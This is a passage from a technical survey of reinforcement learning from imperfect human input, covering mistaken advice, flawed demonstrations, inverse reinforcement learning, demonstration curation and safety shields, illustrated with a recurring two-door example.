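1. The agent keeps a confidence value for each flag, which is the number of episodes in which it found the flag divided by the number in which it didn't. If this falls below 0.3, it marks the flag for checking.
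2. The next time it enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room, trying every move from every square once.
3. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence value and carries on. If it doesn't, it deletes the flag from its knowledge of the maze.
4. A planning program computes a new plan from the corrected knowledge.

Checking begins only after a few hundred episodes, since an agent that has barely learned to walk through the maze will miss real flags too. Soon afterwards, the revising agents performed as well as agents given a correct plan from the start. The result was similar with up to eight nonexistent flags. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (2013), a shorter paper, also describes correcting plans that left out real flags. If the agent came across an omitted flag, it added the flag to its knowledge and replanned.

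The article doesn't compare these agents with one that had no plan, and a designer would need that comparison to decide whether to use a doubtful plan at all. But Efthymiadis and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Grześ and Kudenko in which a flawed plan was sometimes worse than none. In *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Efthymiadis reports that agents that revised the flawed plan did better overall than those that kept it and those that had no plan.

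This method would not correct the person in the two-door task. Their plan is "enter the right-hand room and take the prize", and the agent finds a prize there every time, so its confidence in the plan never falls. The plan is accurate about that room but omits the better prize. The version of the method that adds missing goals could fix this, but only if the agent happened to go left.

Searching a room is also impractical outside a simulation, because the agent jumps back to squares with untried moves instead of walking there. If a flag appeared only some of the time, the agent would keep deleting it and putting it back. Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, replaced the search with a rough map that gives a probability $P$ to each move between rooms and each flag pickup. After every episode, the agent updates each of them:

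$$P \leftarrow P + \alpha\,(1 - P) \ \text{ if it happened}, \qquad P \leftarrow P + \alpha\,(0 - P) \ \text{ if it didn't}.$$

It then recalculates the potentials from the map. Efthymiadis and Kudenko found that this worked about as well as plan revision in the flag maze. It could also correct wrong knowledge in a random environment, where a small drone searched a building and might be caught on the way. But the update treats a move the agent never tried the same as an impossible one. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, ten trips to the right would lower the probability of entering the left-hand room from 1 to 0.35, although nothing blocks the left door.

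### Jumping at Goombas

People often give advice without saying when it applies, such as "jump on enemies" in a Super Mario game. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) attaches this kind of advice to a type of object. Whenever Mario meets that object, the agent follows the advice a set number of times and then relies on its own experience. It learns Q-values for each action based on the object's position relative to Mario.

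One piece of advice was to jump right at Goombas, which are walking enemies. The agent learned that this was good advice when a Goomba was at a middle distance to Mario's right and bad advice when it was above him, without the teacher having to state a distance. The result is similar to the corrected thresholds in RRSVM, except that the agent collects its own examples. Because it followed the advice everywhere, it also experienced the situations where the advice failed.

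Krening and colleagues also tested advice they expected to earn as little reward as possible. After 400 trials, agents with that advice fell into 34% of the chasms they met, the same as agents without advice. Agents with the best advice from participants fell into about 16%. Adding warnings, such as not to move right into an enemy, roughly doubled the reward the agent collected around various objects.

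The agents' exploration rate started at 80% and never fell below 15%, which may have helped them recover. Bad advice about a chasm is also easy to expose because Mario falls in.

One robot-soccer system only partly fits this group of designs. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, trained three simulated players to keep the ball from two opponents. A separate advice unit added 2 to the value of any action a rule recommended and subtracted 2 from any action it advised against. The advice unit never changed, but the players could cancel a bad rule by learning a lower value for the recommended action. Because they learned values separately for different parts of the situation, they would have to relearn that correction in each part, whereas Maclin and Shavlik's network could weaken a whole rule by reducing one weight.

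Kuhlmann and colleagues tried four rules they thought of while watching the players. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres consistently improved on learning without advice, and so did advice to pass to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the field. Advice to pass when the way to a teammate was clear helped less. Advice against passing along the edges seemed to help in only one of five runs. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one, perhaps because conflicting rules cancelled each other out. The researchers didn't test a rule they knew was wrong.

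### Choosing among old policies

An agent with several sources of advice can try each and use the ones that bring the most reward. In policy reuse, the sources are policies the agent learned for earlier tasks. Fernández and Veloso, in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gave a simulated robot 100 steps to reach a goal in an office with many rooms. Before each episode, the agent chooses between its old policies and the one it is learning, giving policy $j$ the probability

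$$P_j = \frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_p e^{\tau W_p}},$$

where $W_j$ is the average return the agent has received when using that policy. The number $\tau$ starts at 0, which makes all policies equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per episode. If one policy has brought an average of 0.15 and another 0.05, the odds favour the first by about 1.6 to 1 after 100 episodes and 7.4 to 1 after 400.

When the agent picks an old policy, it always follows that policy on the first step. The probability of following it then falls by 5% at each step, to less than half by the fifteenth. The agent increasingly follows its own policy instead, and it always learns its Q-values from the new task's rewards.

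An agent that reused one unsuitable policy did worse than one that learned from scratch and always took the best-looking action. Its average return stayed below 0.05, compared with almost 0.1. With a policy for a goal in the same room, the return reached about 0.2 after 400 episodes. When the agent could choose from a library that included a suitable policy, its average return ended above 0.25. Fernández and Veloso's later paper, *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (2013), shows that the new policy became the most likely choice after about 400 episodes.

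If every policy in the library was unsuitable, the agent did about as well as one that learned from scratch without exploring. Fernández and Veloso describe this as falling back on the best strategy available. But in their own comparison, the agent with the unsuitable library ended with a lower return than one that learned from scratch with exploration.

The two-door task shows the same weakness. With these settings, an agent that reuses "go right" always follows it on the first step, when it chooses a door. When the agent uses its own policy instead, it takes the door with the higher value, so once it has learned something about the prize on the right, it never goes left again.

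*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a very similar mistake. The advice rewarded an agent for going east, which led it to an easy prize of 5 instead of the best goal. An ε-greedy selector chose between learning with and without the advice, and never gave the advice up. The advised learner reached its small prize quickly while the unadvised one was still searching, so comparing their rewards to date favoured the bad advice. The paper's two proposed selectors, UPIES and RPIES, recovered the optimal policy.

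### The cost of trying the other door

How long an agent takes to overrule advice depends on how it explores. Efthymiadis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and an ε-greedy exploration rate of 0.1. Suppose an ordinary Q-learner with those rates has followed the mistaken advice long enough to value the right door at 2, and has never gone left. The value of the left door then grows slowly, because the prize first has to raise the value of the exit behind it:

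| Trips through the left door | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimated value | 0 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

The agent overrules the advice after its ninth trip through the left door. It goes left on only one visit in twenty, so nine trips take about 180 visits on average, and on 171 of them it collects 2 instead of 10. At an exploration rate of 0.01, it would take about 1,800 visits. R-MAX needs only one trip through the left door because it seeks out whatever it hasn't tried.

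Now suppose the person was right to warn the agent, because the left door leads to a hole with a penalty of 1,000. Until the agent goes left, its experience is the same as in the original task. R-MAX falls into the hole once. The Q-learner falls in about nine times in 180 visits and keeps falling in once every twenty visits for as long as it explores. The exploration that protects an agent from wrong advice also makes it test correct warnings. In a simulation this wastes time, but the first test might destroy a real robot. Toro Icarte and colleagues give unsafe or costly exploration as a reason for using advice.

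The advice must also stop influencing the agent's actions at some point. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) considers an agent that multiplies its own action probabilities by an adviser's. Suppose an ε-greedy agent has learned to choose the better of two actions 90% of the time, but the adviser gives that action a probability of 1%. After the products are rescaled to sum to 1, the agent takes the better action only about 8% of the time, and further learning doesn't change this. A *policy gradient* learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly, can reduce the worse action's probability to zero, and the advice then has no effect. But it first has to learn from the better action, which it initially takes only 1% of the time if it starts with no preference.

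In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that always followed stored advice failed to drive an underpowered car up a hill when some of the advice was wrong. The bad moves kept the car from building up speed. Gradually relying less on the advice avoided this failure, but could have lowered performance if the advice had been perfect.

An agent that follows advice only some of the time can also frustrate its teachers, because it seems to ignore them, as Krening and Feigh (2019) found in *Newtonian Action Advice*. Their agent always follows the latest advice stored for a state and uses what it has learned only in states with no stored advice. In their tests, it earned more reward than policy shaping and frustrated people less. They accept that its behavior may be slightly worse than optimal, because many people want a task done their way and a teacher who notices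 a mistake can correct it with new advice.

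## Demonstrations by imperfect demonstrators

People can often perform a task that they would find hard to describe in rules or score step by step. They might steer a robot arm by remote control while a computer records each state and the action they took in it. Designers mostly ask for demonstrations when nobody has specified a reward for the task, so the learner usually has no reward to check the demonstrator's actions against.

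### Copying the choices

*Behavioural cloning* treats the recordings as ordinary training examples, with the state as the question and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The learner adjusts its policy to minimise

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action the person took in state $s_i$. The loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did.

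Suppose several people give ten demonstrations of the two-door task, and most of them share the false belief, so seven demonstrations use the right-hand door and three use the left-hand one. A clone that chooses the right-hand door 70% of the time has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. A policy that chooses the left-hand door 99% of the time would earn 9.92 per trip, but its loss is 3.23, so training would move it away from the better behaviour.

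The clone earns an average of $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$, the same as the demonstrators, if it picks actions at random in the learned proportions. If it always takes the most common action, it earns 2 out of a possible 10, because it repeats the demonstrators' most common mistake every time. Always taking the most common action helps when mistakes are in the minority. With seven demonstrations to the left and three to the right, it raises the clone's average from 7.6 to 10.

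If all ten demonstrations go to the right, the loss can fall to zero. As with a reward model, a close fit doesn't show that the people chose correctly. Loss can also be a poor guide to success in practice. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved many versions of each clone during training and tested them all in simulation. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on unseen demonstrations, or the last version, gave success rates 10% to 100% below that of the best version.

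### Errors the clone adds

An agent that clones its demonstrator can fail even if the demonstrator is perfect. The agent has learned only from states the demonstrator visited, so one small error can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it's more likely to make another. If it has a 1% chance of straying from familiar states at each step, only about 37% of its runs will go 100 steps without straying.

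Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use a bound that shows why early errors matter most:

$$D(\rho_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{demo}}) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of time spent in each state, $T$ is the length of the task and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight $T-t$ is the number of steps left. In a 100-step task, a difference between clone and demonstrator has a weight of 99 at the first step and 10 at the ninetieth.

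DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) is a well-known remedy for these compounding errors. The clone acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the clone learns to recover by training on those answers along with the original demonstrations. But the person in the hall would answer "right" every time, so DAgger would only reinforce that mistake.

Harm can also arise when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two good drivers steer round a tree, one turning 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. A clone that outputs a single angle and minimises its squared error learns the average, 0 degrees, and drives into the tree. A clone that learns a distribution with several peaks can keep both manoeuvres and pick one. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced such a distribution with a single action, success on data from several people fell significantly, with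 a relative drop of 58% in a task where two robot arms hand over a hammer. However, a distribution with two peaks doesn't separate styles from mistakes, so the 70% and 30% at the two doors would look like two styles.

### Better and worse operators

Mandlekar and colleagues also measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters, using the robomimic datasets. Six people each steered simulated robot arms through 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). The less skilled operators took longer. The researchers trained a plain clone, which uses only the current state, and a clone with a memory of recent steps. The table shows success rates in per cent for moving a can into a bin and for fitting a square nut over a rod.

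| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 by one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones lowered the plain clone's success rate with the nut from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the clone with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. People's movements depend on what they have just been doing as well as on what they see, which may be why memory lets a clone learn from clumsy demonstrations. Skill still mattered more than quantity, as the clone with memory succeeded less often when trained on all 300 demonstrations from the six operators (78.0%) than when trained on 200 from one skilled person. These figures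 are for the best version from each training run, so they overstate how well every method performs.

The worse operators were clumsy but understood the task. In a separate test, one operator gave two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of the bin in the other. A clone that copied these demonstrations faithfully would throw away about half the cans, but the plain clone succeeded 64.0% of the time and the clone with memory 70.0%.

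Two reinforcement-learning algorithms designed for recorded data did worse, at 44.7% and 6.0%, even though the task reward marked which attempts had succeeded. A learner can therefore fail to reject bad demonstrations even when it has the information to do so. A third algorithm, which combined learned values with a memory of recent steps, reached 75.3%.

### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

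*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. The learner can then act sensibly in states that no demonstrator visited, and in principle could pursue the demonstrator's goal better than the demonstrator did.

A common version is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If $\mu(\xi)$ counts the features along a trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ holds their weights, the model assumes that

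$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \mu(\xi)},$$

and the learner changes the weights in the direction

$$\mu_{\text{demo}} - \mu_{\pi}.$$

The algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators collected more often than its own policy does, and stops when the two rates match. If the features are the left and right prizes, it stops once its policy also goes right 70% of the time. In the learned reward, the right prize is then worth $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ more than the left one. An agent that maximises this reward goes right every time and earns 2, while a clone that copies the demonstrators' proportions earns 4.4 on average.

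The same idea often takes the form of a *noisily rational* demonstrator, who chooses actions with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and at high values they almost always take the best action. At $\beta = 0.1$, a person who knows the left door is worth 10 and the right door 2 still goes right 31% of the time. A learner using this model can therefore interpret three trips to the right out of ten as mistakes by someone who prefers the left prize. It then goes left every time and outperforms the demonstrator.

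Seven trips to the right out of ten don't fit a person who wants the larger prize and sometimes slips. However low $\beta$ is, the model never makes the worse door more likely than the better one, so the best explanation is that the demonstrators want the right-hand prize. In fact they want the larger prize and are wrong about where it is. The model allows for slips and unusual goals but not for false beliefs, so the learner mistakes the systematic error for a goal, and more demonstrations of the same kind strengthen the inferred preference. A negative $\beta$ would also fit the choices, just as a consistency below 0.5 can explain a teacher's labels, so the learner has to assume that people are trying to get what they want.

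Misreading a demonstrator's goal can do more harm than copying their actions, because the learner also pursues the misread goal in new situations. If someone later built a side passage to the right-hand prize, the clone would have no demonstrations of using the passage, but an agent with the inferred reward would take it.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note that maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional errors but still look for a reward that justifies what the demonstrator did. They cite earlier methods that avoided this by using extra information. Syed and Schapire let the designer specify which features count for or against the agent, and Shiarlis and colleagues used demonstrations labelled as failures. In the hall, knowing that a bigger prize is better would be enough to send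 the agent left, provided prize size was one of the features.

Troussard and colleagues tried choosing demonstrations without any extra information. Their learner starts with the trajectories that are most probable under its current reward and adds less probable ones later. On three grid worlds, this roughly halved the final error compared with using the whole batch at every step. But every demonstration came from an optimal policy. If most demonstrations contained the same mistake, this learner could adopt the mistake first and use the correct demonstrations last.

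### Ranking the demonstrations

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, requires a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It treats the higher-ranked demonstration in each pair as preferred, fits a reward to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, and trains a policy on that reward.

Suppose three people are asked to walk as far as possible and manage one, two and three metres. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward that makes stopping after about two metres sensible. An agent that learns from a ranking with the longest walk on top can infer that distance is good, so it keeps walking.

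Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations for each game from a game-playing program at different stages of its training. They hid the score from the learner and compared T-REX with a cloning method that also learned from the screen without access to the actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
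| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while cloning never matched the average demonstration. But the reward T-REX learned wasn't always the intended one. In Pong, it was higher for long, close games. In Q\*bert, it predicted the true score poorly, and the agent got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Hero, the agent trained on the learned reward scored zero.

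The method also tolerates some errors in the ranking. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers introduced these errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking, so they mostly affected demonstrations of similar quality. They also had online workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, with six votes for each pair. The majority vote was only 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

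If people at the two doors rank the trips after seeing the prizes, T-REX learns to go left, even if only one demonstration in ten went left. If they rank the trips by their belief instead, it learns to go right. Rankings are therefore most useful when people can judge a result better than they can produce one.

D-REX, a follow-up method described in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces its own ranking. The learner clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. This replaces the person's ranking with an assumption that random noise makes the clone's behaviour worse.

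Adding noise improves a clone of a demonstrator who is mistaken about the doors. The clone always goes right and earns 2. If a coin toss replaces its choice on a share $\varepsilon$ of trips, it earns $2 + 4\varepsilon$, so the noisiest version is the best, but D-REX ranks it last. D-REX would therefore learn a reward that favours the right-hand door. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks. Its own method estimates differences in expertise from the demonstrations themselves, without assuming that performance falls steadily with noise.

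### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If a dataset records who gave each demonstration, the learner can look for differences in skill between people. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method that models each person as a mixture of the best policy and random choice. ILEED estimates the policy and each person's skill together, and lets skill vary by state because someone may be good at only part of a task.

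Suppose a careless person goes right on six of eight trips, and a steady person goes left on all three of theirs. Together they go right six times and left five times. If right is best, the steady person must have been choosing at random and gone left three times by luck, whereas if left is best, the careless person was choosing at random. Under a model of this kind, the second explanation is about 2.8 times as likely, so the agent goes left.

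The result reverses when the mistake is consistent. If one person mistakenly goes right seven times out of seven and another correctly goes left three times out of three, the model takes the mistaken person for the expert. It assumes that one of the two chooses at random, and three identical choices are 16 times as likely by chance as seven. Estimates of a teacher's reliability that rest only on agreement have the same weakness.

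### Adding the task reward

When the task does have a reward, the learner can start from the demonstrations and improve on them. Human-Agent Transfer, which Taylor, Suay and Chernova introduced in 2011, turns demonstrations into rules that guide a reinforcement learner. The learner can add a bonus to the action the rules recommend, choose an extra action that follows the rules, or follow the rules with a probability that falls over time, as in policy reuse. All three versions significantly improved learning in simulated robot soccer, and the best result came from combining the best demonstrations of two teachers.

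A mistaken demonstration then acts much like mistaken advice that only steers exploration, provided that the learner eventually stops imitating. Some methods never stop. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, for example, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the learner unless the demonstrator's action has a higher Q-value than every other action by a set margin. If the correct values are 10 for the left door and 2 for the right, that term stays large whenever the learner trains on a demonstration of going right. It pushes the right door's value up and the left door's down, against the task reward. Brown and colleagues report that a system using this kind of loss often did significantly worse than its demonstrator, even after thousands of additional human comparisons.

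*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2018) removed the conflict by using a single reward-based objective for both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. Training on the demonstrations lowers the values of actions that nobody demonstrated, but later experience can raise them again. If the demonstrations leave the right door with a value of 2 and the left with a value of 0, a softmax agent still goes left on about one trip in eight, so it soon finds the reward of 10 there. In driving games, agents trained with this method recovered from poor demonstrations and outperformed the demonstrators.

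### Keeping the demonstrations that work

Robots that learn by cloning now have very large datasets, but more data does not always help. Hejna and colleagues give the example of DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. OpenVLA's developers sharply reduced DROID's weight in training their general-purpose robot model because the data was lowering performance. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to select useful demonstrations automatically.

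*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses the robot's own successes and failures to decide which demonstrations to keep. The method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy to imitate all the demonstrations and has the robot attempt the task with it. A small network then learns to predict from the robot's position whether an attempt will succeed. Demo-SCORE applies this network to the original demonstrations, discards those that resemble failed attempts and trains a new policy on the rest.

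In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. It still reached 92.0% when the network learned from only 10 attempts by each saved version of the clone. On four tasks with real robot arms, the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The original clone never succeeded at a harder task, filling a cup with jelly beans. The researchers scored its attempts by the stages it completed, and the new clone finished the whole task 20% of the time.

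Every demonstration in the Demo-SCORE experiments had succeeded. The method tended to discard those in which the person approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. The robot couldn't reproduce these techniques reliably, but people could make them work, so a person reviewing the recordings might see nothing wrong.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the effect of each demonstration more directly. An *influence function* approximates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. CUPID adds up these effects over every action in a set of test attempts:

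$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The inner term, $\Psi_a$, measures how much a step $(s,a)$ of demonstration $\xi$ raised the probability of the action $a'$ that the robot took in attempt $\tau$. $H$ is the number of steps, and $R$ is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failure. A demonstration that made the robot more likely to take the actions it took in failed attempts gets a negative score.

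In an experiment by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, people slid the bin, and in the rest they picked it up and repositioned it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, so that sliding became unreliable. The clone always slid the bin and failed every time. A new clone trained on demonstrations chosen by CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Demo-SCORE can't be used here because its network needs some successes to learn from, and the first clone had none.

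CUPID also helped when the demonstrations were correct but the robot had learned the wrong rule from them. A robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background. The clone therefore tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even when there was a book on top, which then fell. Rebalancing the data raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each rate on the real robot comes from only 25 attempts, but the differences are large.

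These methods depend on a correct definition of success. If any prize counts, every trip through either door succeeds, and Demo-SCORE and CUPID have no basis for dropping a demonstration. If only the prize of 10 counts, they can drop the seven trips through the right-hand door and keep the three through the left. If all ten trips go through the right-hand door, there is no demonstration of the better door to keep.

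Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, uses no reward or test attempts. It scores demonstrations by their contribution to the *mutual information* between states and actions,

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score favours data in which actions vary overall but are predictable in each state. Such data are easier to clone. DemInf improved success rates on robomimic by 5 to 10%, and on several real tasks it beat a random selection of the same size. On one of them, putting a pen in a cup, keeping all the data worked slightly better.

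A consistent mistake is predictable, so DemInf might keep it and discard the correct minority. In a building where people take many different actions in other rooms, discarding the three demonstrations that correctly go left would make the remaining choices in the hall predictable and hardly change the overall variety of actions. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that a long pause similarly scores well, although the robot makes no progress. In Agia and colleagues' bin task, DemInf treated the varied movements of picking up the bin as a sign of poor quality, and the resulting clone kept sliding the bin.

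Human ratings don't reliably identify the demonstrations that train the best policies. On robomimic, DemInf selected the demonstrations that people had rated highest, yet policies cloned from CUPID's selection performed as well as or better than those cloned from DemInf's. The benefit of selecting data also varied by task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstration reduced success on the square nut task.

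### Learning from experience and corrections

A robot can also keep all its demonstrations and learn which parts to follow. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The system starts with a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

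An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than the value function had predicted. The learner labels each action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise, then clones all the actions, good and bad. When the robot works, its instructions include the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

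In the two-door task, with seven trips right and three left, the average prize is 4.4. Going left has an advantage of $10 - 4.4 = 5.6$ and going right an advantage of $2 - 4.4 = -2.4$. With a threshold of 0, a clone that follows the positive label always goes left. It learned from the same demonstrations as the original clone, but with the good ones separated from the bad by their prizes.

Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

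People could also take over during some attempts and correct the robot. The system labels all these corrections as positive, whatever their advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots in shops and keeps the labeling rule.

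The policy therefore learns to imitate mistaken corrections. Suppose the robot goes left three times, and on three other trips the person stops it at the left door and steers it right. All six choices are labeled positive, so the clone goes left only half the time and earns 6 on average. The value function could have exposed the mistake, because the corrected trips end with the smaller prize, but the fixed label overrides its estimate. The robot also explores little beyond what people show it and the random variation in its own policy. If every demonstration and correction led to the right, it might never find the prize on the left.

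### Labels from a weaker model

Language models can face the same problem when a less capable supervisor writes their training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor instead of reproducing all its errors. With an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident answers even when they differed from the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The gains were much smaller when the models learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Larger student models agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though all were trained to match its labels. Unlike a clone in the two-door task, the student already had relevant knowledge from its earlier training. Burns and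 colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors, so the student could learn them too.

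## Wrong, missing and contradictory constraints

People use constraints to forbid actions that are too dangerous for an agent to learn about by trying them. A mistaken constraint is hard to correct because the agent doesn't try the actions it forbids. The damage depends on whether the constraint forbids too much, forbids too little or conflicts with another one, and on how the designer enforces it.

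### Shields, cost limits and partial programs

The strictest method blocks forbidden actions with a program that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, the language that Toro Icarte and colleagues used for advice, and adds a rough model of how the environment can respond. A solver treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to such a state.

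One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 more before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. Current software does most of this work for the designer. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically builds the model of a grid world and tells the agent whether each action is allowed. The designer sets the tolerated risk, such as 1% or 0.1%, which determines how far the agent must stay from lava in the grid.

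A softer method limits the harm an agent may cause on average. In a *constrained decision process*, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest return $J$ whose total cost $J_C$ stays within a limit $d$. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, learners often solve this by turning the limit into a price:

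$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the cost is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The learner improves its policy with $\lambda$ fixed, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost was over the limit and lowers it if the cost was under.

Suppose a person wants the agent to use the left door on at most 30% of trips, so each trip to the left counts as 1 toward the limit $d$, which is 0.3 per trip. The left door is then worth $10 - \lambda$ and the right door 2. The agent goes left while $\lambda$ is below 8 and right while it is above, so $\lambda$ rises to about 8 and stays near it. On average the agent goes left on 30% of trips and earns 4.4. The value of $\lambda$ also equals the reward the agent loses for each trip to the left that the limit prevents, which is 8.

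Designers can also write part of the agent's program. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, introduced programs that fix some of the agent's behaviour and let the agent learn what to do at marked choice points. A very simple one is "repeatedly choose right or down", which rules out every policy that goes up or left. For a maze with about 3,600 states, they wrote a program in which the agent chose a corridor and then one of four ways of getting past each obstacle. With this program, the agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that took ordinary Q-learning 9,000,000.

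### A ban on the better door

The mistaken person's constraint, "never open the left door", keeps the agent's return at 2. It also keeps the agent from making the one observation that would show the constraint is wrong. Exploration doesn't help, because the agent picks even its random actions from the allowed ones. When the same instruction was given only as advice, an R-MAX agent tried the left door on its second trip.

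The shield's design determines what the agent learns about the left door. If the shield removes the door from the agent's options, the agent's estimate of the door's value never changes. The shield can also let the agent choose left and then send it right, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of learning from the result. The agent can credit the reward to the action it chose and learn that the left door is worth 2, or it can record a penalty for that action. Neither brings the estimate near 10, and nothing the agent observes contradicts what it has learned.

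This kind of shield provably interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the designer's rule and model. It can't detect that a rule is unnecessary.

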